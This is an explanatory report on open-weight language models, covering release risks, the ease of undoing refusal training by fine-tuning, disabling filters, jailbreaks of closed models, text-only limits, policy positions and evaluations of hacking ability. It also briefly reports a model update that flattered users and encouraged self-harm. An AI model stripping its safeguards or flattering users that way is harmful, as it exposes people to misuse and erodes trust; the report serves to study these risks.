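# Open-weight language models: the risk of misuse, and whether restricting them to text reduces it

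## Open weights, modalities and safeguards

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor use, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its weights has no such control over downloaded copies, and anyone, including people who want to misuse the model, can alter them. Some developers have responded by withholding a model's ability to produce pictures or imitate voices, and others publish text-only models. Whether this makes misuse harder depends on what a downloaded model is and which protections come with it.

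### What a download contains

A language model turns a passage of text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them through small corrections repeated over a huge number of examples. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, including grammar, chemistry and how to write a web page. The weights also store its tendency to decline harmful requests, which developers add late in the process through refusal training.

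Running the largest open-weight models takes a lot of hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 405 gigabytes of memory and need at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors, at about $25,000 each. At the original two bytes per parameter, they fill 810 gigabytes and need eleven. The processors alone therefore cost roughly $200,000 to $300,000, though a user can also rent them. By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek derived from R1 runs on a personal computer.

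Someone with the file and the machines to run it can use the model without an account, a usage limit or an internet connection. They can keep sensitive records on their own premises and study the model's inner workings. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as medical notes or text in a minority language. They can then publish the altered version.

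People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves that term for releases that include the training code and data as well as the weights, under a licence that places few limits on use. Llama does not qualify, because Meta attaches restrictive conditions and releases the weights with only the code for running the model. BLOOM, from the BigScience project, comes with weights, data and code but carries some restrictions on use. Closed models vary too: some developers offer only a chat application, while others let customers send requests from their own programs or even fine-tune the model on the developer's machines. For misuse, the most important distinction is whether the weights have been released.

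### What a developer gives up at release

A closed service runs separate filter programs alongside its model. An input filter inspects each request before the model receives it, and an output filter inspects each answer before the user sees it. Both run on the developer's computers, where the user cannot change or disable them. A developer can publish the same filters with open weights, but whoever runs the model then decides whether to use them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial to disable. The UK AI Security Institute (2025), in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, still recommends them as protection against accidental harm and unsophisticated users, and as a starting point for companies that build products on the model.

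Refusal training is harder to leave out because it is part of the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can change them. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that current safety fine-tuning can be undone within minutes, using a few dozen training examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned versions of thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also weaken its refusals unintentionally. For its own open-weight model, Inkling, Thinking Machines (2026) concludes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that a developer cannot count refusals as a durable safeguard.

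Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to do any of this. The expense of running the largest models further limits who can misuse them, and in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect such misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models. It also points out that the skill barrier offers limited protection, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

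Developers also lose the ability to monitor use when they release a model's weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can identify its users, limit how fast they send requests, and block them. It cannot see how people use a downloaded copy, so it cannot detect a pattern of abuse or trace a harmful output to the person who requested it. It also cannot ensure that generated pictures or recordings are labelled as artificial, because users can run the model without the step that adds the label.

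When a developer releases a model's weights, the one loss it cannot later repair is the ability to withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when they wrote. If OpenAI had found a comparable fault in that model, it could have published a better version but could not have removed the faulty one from anybody's computer. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which obstructs casual users, but a determined user will look for a copy elsewhere. A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

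Closed models are not safe from misuse either. Users get round their refusals with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and some have used developers' own fine-tuning services to weaken the safeguards. Thieves might also take the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case up to December 2025. The developer of a closed model still has a chance to notice misuse and respond.

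### Modalities, and three ways to limit them

A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, audio, video, or robot movements. Text includes computer code, so a model that handles only text can still write software.

"Text-only" may describe what a model reads, what it writes, or both. *Llama Herd Expands*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the two larger models in Meta's Llama 3.2 series accept images and text but write only text, while the two smaller ones read and write only text. Inkling learned from text, images, audio and video, according to Willison (2026) in *Inkling*. Limiting output affects whether a model can produce forged pictures and voices, while limiting input affects what a user can show it when asking for help.

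Developers can limit a model to text in three ways, and the simplest is never to train it to handle anything else. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, is an example. NVIDIA (2026) lists text as its only type of input, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article, lists its output as text. Z.ai designed the model for coding and long-running agent work, so the limit may have more to do with that purpose than with concern about misuse. Its successor, GLM-5.3, is also text-only, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

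A developer can instead train the ability but withhold a component it needs. Kyutai (2025), a French laboratory, did this with Kyutai TTS, a model that reads text aloud. The complete system can imitate a voice from a ten-second recording, using a second network to turn the recording into numbers the speech model can use. Kyutai released the speech model with hundreds of ready-made voices but withheld the second network so that, it said, people's voices would be cloned only with their consent. The example is imperfect because the released model still produces audio and lacks only the means to copy a stranger's voice. Kyutai also did not apply this restriction to its next model, the much smaller Pocket TTS, which it released in January 2026. Anyone who runs Pocket TTS locally can clone a voice from any recording.

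A developer can also train a model to generate images, then disable that ability before release. Meta (2024) built Chameleon to take in and produce any mixture of text and images, but published versions that accept both and produce only text, acknowledging that "risks remain". Chameleon's training data had included images from the start, so the published weights plausibly kept some capacity to generate them. *ANOLE* (2024), a model built on those weights, was an attempt to recover that capacity.

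The three limits differ in how much a downloader has to add to get past them. GLM-5.2 has no hidden ability to handle images, so anyone who wants that ability has to add it. Kyutai TTS is missing one network, and the user needs a substitute for it. With Chameleon, the downloaded file already contains part of what the user needs.

### Which safeguards outlast release

Limiting a model's modalities is one safeguard among many, and the test for each is whether it still restrains someone who has the weights and wants to remove it. The table lists the safeguards in the order a developer would apply them, drawing on lists compiled by Casper and colleagues, Tse and colleagues, and the UK AI Security Institute.

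| Stage | Safeguard | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Data filtering: removing documents on dangerous subjects | Still works, though a user can supply the missing documents |
| Before training | Leaving out a modality | Still works until someone adds the ability |
| During training | Refusal training | Works only while users leave the weights alone |
| During training | Tamper-resistant training, meant to make safeguards harder to undo | Works in part; determined fine-tuning still defeats it |
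| At release | Testing the model with its safeguards stripped | Informs the decision to release; restrains nobody afterwards |
| At release | Staged access, starting with vetted users | Ends when the full download opens |
| At release | Filters published with the model | Work only where the operator keeps them on |
| After release | Monitoring accounts and banning users | Fails for downloaded copies; works on hosted services |
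| After release | Withdrawing or replacing the model | Slows its spread; existing copies remain |
| After release | Watermarks and other means of tracing copies | Work in part; a skilled user can remove them |

The measures that hold up best are those taken before the model exists because, as Tse and colleagues explain, a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Of these measures, filtering the training data has the strongest results so far, at least for specialised knowledge such as biology. The measures that fail outright are mainly the ones that closed services rely on most, so a developer cannot simply reuse a closed model's safety plan for an open one.

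Testing before release gives a developer a last chance to reconsider, though it protects nobody directly. The relevant test is of the model after the kinds of changes a hostile user might make. Tse and colleagues recommend estimating how much more dangerous a model's abilities are without its safeguards than with them, and cite evidence that this gap widens as models grow. Few developers have published such work. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since done the same for Inkling, training versions that comply with harmful requests and measuring what they could do.

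Staged access delays the publication of a model's weights, which can't be undone, and allows time to gather evidence about its safety. Z.ai first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Keeping the weights closed is the most reliable measure for a model that looks dangerous, and the UK AI Security Institute also includes it in its list of measures.

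### Uplift and the main kinds of misuse

Bengio and colleagues divide malicious use into four domains. The first is crime and abuse, in which people use models to produce non-consensual intimate imagery and material for scams, fraud and blackmail. The second is influence and manipulation, the use of generated content to change what people believe or do. In experiments, such content can be as effective as human writing. The third is cyberattacks, in which intruders use models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AI companies have reported that criminals and state-linked groups have used models this way in real operations. The fourth is biological and chemical misuse, in which people use models for help with making or releasing a pathogen, toxin or poisonous chemical. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models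 would meaningfully help novices do this.

How much a model matters in any of these domains depends on its uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available. Researchers measure uplift by giving people a task and access to the model, then comparing their results with a baseline, such as the results of people who have only the internet. A model may answer many dangerous questions and still provide little uplift if a search engine answers them equally well. The result can therefore depend on the choice of baseline. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with open-weight models that anyone could already download, and found that even the versions of Inkling with refusals removed gave no new uplift on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks. This comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is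 already available. It doesn't show how large the absolute risk from all such models has become.

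## Three views on releasing capable weights

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft organised an open letter against restrictions. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed somewhat late. Anthropic did not sign and was the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

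Almost nobody in this dispute objects to publishing weak models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in a statement on Anthropic's website replying to the letter. People disagree about models that might help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some would publish even these unless the release clearly adds to what anyone can already do. Others would withhold any model above a certain level of danger. A third group would decide how open each model should be based on tests and the safeguards built into its weights. The positions overlap, and several of the best-known participants do not fully match any one of them.

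### The case for open release

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, set out an early version of this case in 2024. It judged each danger by marginal risk, meaning the risk that public weights added beyond that from closed models, search engines and existing hacking tools. In *Public Safety*, the chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, the agency concluded that no model of the time, open or closed, helped more with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks than the internet already did. It added that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so better information may not remove the main obstacle. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear, partly because attackers could already download capable tools for free.

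The finding on weapons is now somewhat dated because several companies added safeguards in 2025, but the agency's approach to the question is still in use. Before publishing their open models, OpenAI and Thinking Machines both compared them with what was already available.

The benefits to research are the least disputed part of the case for release. Understanding how a model arrives at its answers usually requires examining its parameters, which a closed service does not expose. University groups and non-profits that could never afford to train a large model can study a downloaded one, check its developer's claims and test defences. NTIA gives the example of Llama 2, which let outsiders work on training from human feedback, a method OpenAI had introduced while keeping its own weights closed. Tse and colleagues add that testers who hold the weights can rehearse an attack with the same tools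 a real adversary would use, which gives a more realistic result than typing prompts into a closed service.

Open weights also help people who need privacy, including those who defend computer systems. A company investigating a break-in may have logs and customer records that it cannot send to an outside provider, but it can analyze them with a model on its own machines. When Hugging Face dealt with a security breach in the summer of 2026, it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in its defense, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The signatories of the industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also argue that "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to those of attackers.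 They acknowledge "real and distinct risks", since nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. But they think closed models have risks too, because outsiders cannot see how these models fail and a few providers become single points of failure.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues for release mainly on the grounds that power should not be concentrated. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from August 2026, he asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he writes, courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he argues that a single owner of a superhuman system could hack into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their software. He thinks the most dangerous course is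 for leading laboratories to keep the powerful models they train to themselves, because no other system could then check them. He accepts that some people will misuse the models available to them, but he expects defenders to stay ahead because they will have more computing power and, in some cases, better models.

He sounded less sure in July 2025, when he gave the risks of superintelligence as a reason for Meta to be selective about its releases, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. With the 2026 essay, Meta announced that it was releasing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would release those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them, so even he allows that a model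 could fail.

The total benefits are hard to estimate. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and used related figures instead, such as an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2% to national output in the long run. Most participants in the debate also have a financial stake in it. Nvidia sells the processors that downloaded models run on, Microsoft and Amazon rent out those processors, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

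The case for open release is weakest on biology. Zuckerberg observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would rather control physical materials than knowledge. If harmful cases begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". A developer can change how it releases its next model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

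### The case for withholding dangerous models

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. It found the model only a few months behind two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, The Next Web reported. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," said SaferAI's Henry Papadatos. If two models are equally capable but only one will help anyone who asks, that one is more dangerous.

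Papadatos therefore holds that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This is a good objection to the Hugging Face example in particular. Hugging Face is a software company whose engineers know these models well, so its success is weak evidence about organisations that take months to install patches, where an attacker needs to find only one unpatched machine.

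Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that open weights speed up safety research, including his own group's, and help to share power. But he warned that once the models improve enough to have dangerous capabilities, "it is impossible to prevent bad actors from using them". He also said that someone who wanted humanity to disappear could instruct a very powerful model to pursue its own goals against everybody else's, a harm that most writers on open weights leave out. Tse and colleagues exclude such loss of control from their framework, arguing that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

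Bengio said in the talk that models powerful enough for this were not yet available, and he proposed no rule for deciding which weights to publish. His premises tend to support withholding the most dangerous weights. By the launch of the 2026 report, he thought several concerns were no longer theoretical, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), but he was speaking of AI risks in general rather than open weights.

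Amodei wants the law to require testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, for cyber and biological risks and for signs that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. He thinks those tests should show whether open models are in fact more dangerous. Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business, and he replies that the company "has never advocated for a ban". He argues that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

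Amodei agrees with much of the industry letter but not with its claim about defence. He fears that in biology a capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. He does not say what should happen to a model that fails its tests. But a compulsory test before release would have little point unless failing it could stop the release. His position therefore lies between withholding dangerous models outright and letting the evidence decide case by case.

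### The case for matching openness to the evidence

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, think open versus closed is a false choice. They want developers to earn openness through risk assessment and demonstrated safety. They complain that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In a shorter essay, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they propose stricter conditions for more advanced models, and foresee limiting some to verified users with approved purposes. They also want governments to prepare for misuse that these conditions don't prevent, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA more rigorously and raising security standards for power grids.

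The UK AI Security Institute has a similar view. Its researchers call open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI", but they also consider not publishing a high-risk system a strong defence. The two techniques they rate highest are filtering the training data, which lowers the risk, and auditing with full access to the weights, which measures the risk by letting testers alter the model as a hostile user might. The institute says its ratings are its technical staff's best guesses and that no current method gives a hard guarantee.

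The most detailed scheme is the joint framework of Concordia AI and Z.ai, by Tse and colleagues. It takes its thresholds, called red lines and yellow lines, from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and mass manipulation. Yellow lines are early signs that a developer needs stronger precautions.

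To judge how close a release comes to a line, a developer weighs four things:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will run the model, which for a download could be anywhere.
- **Threat source:** who or what might cause harm with it, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to groups with resources comparable to the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them, rather than what the model does as published.
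- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the damage and recover from it.

A release crosses the threshold when the danger it creates exceeds what society can absorb. An open model therefore reaches the threshold at a lower capability than a closed one. A model that gives useful help with hacking may be tolerable behind filters and account checks but too dangerous to offer as a download. The threshold can also move. If hospitals and power companies repaired their software faster, a developer could safely publish a model that would be too dangerous today.

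The result puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the full weights, provided the risk stays acceptable even with the safeguards removed. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages, limits access to vetted users, or hosts the model itself while deciding whether to release the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only defences outside the model remain.

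Tse and colleagues attach no numbers to the factors and ask for an overall judgement rather than a separate test of each, so two careful developers could reach opposite decisions about the same model. Z.ai published GLM-5.2, the model that refused none of SaferAI's tasks, without a safety framework, according to The Next Web. It was more cautious with GLM-5.3, which it released in stages.

### Marginal against absolute risk

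Advocates of open release usually compare a new model with what people can already get. Their critics ask how dangerous the world becomes after many such releases. The two approaches can give very different answers, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that 100 people a year attempt some harmful project and that two of them succeed with only a search engine. Developers then publish a series of models, each of which adds two successes a year. They all follow the same rule, which is to publish a new model if it adds no more than three successes a year to what the best available model already allows. The first ten releases all meet this rule, but by then 22 people succeed each year, eleven times as many as at the start. If the developers had instead agreed on a fixed limit of ten successes a year, they could have published the first four models but not the fifth, which would have raised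 the number to 12.

Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases can compound in this way even when each release looks acceptable. They advise developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend warrants a different threshold. Özcan and colleagues object that existing models are "a moving target" for comparison. They note that OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than other models, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

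There is still a strong argument for the marginal comparison. Suppose a rival has already published the fifth model in the example, and another developer has built an equally capable one. Withholding the new model would prevent no attacks, and researchers and businesses would lose its other benefits. For a single developer in that position, the marginal figure is what matters. A fixed limit reduces the danger only if it binds the rival too, which is why Amodei says that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest.

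Anthropic has made the marginal argument about its own models. In June 2026 an export-control order restricted access to two of them by nationality. The company could not practically enforce this on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said other models, including GPT-5.5, already offered the capability in question. The publication compared this with the industry letter's case for open weights. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a company can switch a closed model off again, unlike released weights, if the argument proves wrong.

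Even for a single release, the estimate of added risk depends on which alternatives a developer counts. The relevant comparison is with the help that a malicious person can actually obtain. Comparing an open model with an equally skilled closed one makes the added risk look like zero, but SaferAI's results suggest that the closed model would have refused many of the requests. Malicious people can still get some help from closed models. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects) for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the developers can at least patch these.

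### A text-only limit in the debate

No prominent holder of any of these views appears to propose a text-only limit as a safety measure. The industry letter does not mention one, and neither do Zuckerberg and Amodei in their own statements. The UK AI Security Institute and Tse and colleagues each compiled a long list of safeguards for open-weight models, and neither list includes it. In their essay, Özcan and colleagues instead ask for tamper resistance, the removal of dangerous knowledge, and restricted access.

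The likely reason is that the dangers they have in mind mostly involve text. A model can write attack code or explain a laboratory method without processing images. GLM-5.2, which alarmed SaferAI, reads and writes only text.

A few of their concerns apply to other modalities. NTIA cited experts who expected models to become better laboratory assistants as they learned to handle more kinds of data, and it listed voice cloning among the ways open models could help attackers deceive people. Tse and colleagues worry about forged images, audio and video from models that people run without any labelling. A developer might cite these concerns as reasons to withhold a modality, although neither NTIA's safety chapter nor the framework recommends doing so. Kyutai's decision to withhold voice cloning and Meta's decision to withhold image generation were about particular products.

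Modular training is the proposal in this debate most similar to a text-only limit. Amodei mentions it as promising, and Anthropic has worked on it with a company called AE Studio. During training, the developer confines selected capabilities to separate parts of the model, then leaves some of those parts out of the published weights. A text-only release similarly withholds the component that handles images or voices, but with modular training the developer chooses what to remove by how dangerous it is. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated the method only at small scale.

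### The facts that divide the camps

The dispute is partly about values, such as how much concentration of power to accept for the sake of safety. Much of the rest is about facts, starting with how far open models trail closed ones. A long lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers can download equally good ones. It also means most open releases add little to what closed models can already do. Tse and colleagues therefore ask for light checks on models well below the frontier and the most intensive checks on any open model that exceeds it.

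The value of restricting open models to text depends on how much harm text alone enables and how much other modalities add. If a text-only model already gives substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, restricting models to text leaves the most serious dangers in place, and the argument for withholding weights applies to text-only models too. If a large share of the harm comes from generating voices and pictures, or from reading photographs, a developer could remove that share and still publish a useful model.

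Such a limit would help only if it lasted, and one precedent from outside language models is discouraging. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data from a class of viruses that infect humans. The viruses are not known to cause disease, but the center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability is "far from final".

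The same doubt applies to every other safeguard built into the weights. Those who would match openness to the evidence hope that filtered training data or tamper-resistant training will hold up against a determined user, so that developers can make some capable models safe enough to publish. If no safeguard holds up, every model with dangerous capabilities will fail their tests, and in practice they will agree with Papadatos.

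## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models of different ages. The strongest closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used such scores to calculate a capability lag. When an open model's weights become public, its lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 64 days before Kimi's weights came out, so the lag at release was 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

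The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. The previous best was Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Muse Spark Open is very probably the version of Muse Spark 1.2 that Meta had promised, with extra safety training. He ranks it above GLM-5.2 and below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

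Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95. A lag in time also doesn't measure how much more capable the best closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. GLM-5.2 had 51 points on a related index, while Claude Fable 5 had 60. If closed models have just made a large jump, an open model can have a short lag and still be much weaker than the best of them.

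### Why the answer depends on the test

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines many tests into one score, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

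P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

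DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks it reported, whereas CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results and included tests that are not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

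So the objection that benchmarks overstate open models' ability is right, at least for programming. Developers may have tuned their models to well-known tests. Even without such tuning, some public tests would show little difference in ability, because the best models now get nearly everything right. On one set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

The gap also appears wider on longer tasks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two sets of outside data. Open models were four months behind closed ones on an index of mathematics, coding and reasoning tests, and up to eight months behind on tests by the non-profit METR, which measure the length of task a model can complete. AISI suggested that developers behind the leaders might concentrate more on mainstream benchmarks, or that open models might struggle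 more with long tasks.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 4.4 months, based on METR's data. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and the length they could handle had been doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 1.74-fold increase takes about 4.4 months (5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4). Mozilla promotes open models, but its estimate is close to one from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into its own index. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, compared with about three months in October 2025.

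All these figures are imprecise. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. It would be weaker than GPT-5, from August 2025, at the bottom of that range and nearly equal to GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, at the top. Some of the uncertainty probably affects every model's score alike, so comparisons between models are more reliable than this range suggests, but a one-month difference between two estimates still means little.

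### The lag in hacking ability

For misuse, a lag on dangerous tasks matters more than a lag on school mathematics. The best measurements of that lag are for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight need an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

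The second kind is a simulated company network, which the model has to attack from start to finish without help. The main one, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes).

AISI concluded that the open models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months. The table shows AISI's results beside CAISI's.

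| Evaluator | Test | Open model | Nearest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
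| CAISI | Several hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the network attack, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Newer closed models were already far ahead, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completing the attack on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

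The token limit can change such results greatly. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the testers let it use up to 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. The same study estimated that GLM-5, an earlier open model, was 5.7 months behind closed models.

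Later estimates don't show the gap closing further. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a combined measure of hacking ability. Here too, the model did better on the test its developer chose than on the broader measure.

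### From a lag to a forecast

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. If open models trail by four to seven months, AISI's figure for the lag, one would do the same between August and November. With the 2025 lag, the forecast would have been October at the earliest.

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which completed the network in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot had planned to release the weights by 27 July and has since released them, as TechInformed reported. If it kept to that schedule, anyone could download a model with this ability little more than three months after a closed model first showed it.

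Although Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, it was still far less skilled than the best American models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models, two of which completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best closed models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern. Kimi K3 could solve some long attack scenarios that had defeated every publicly evaluated model at the end of 2025, but closed models were still clearly more reliable on the hardest ones.

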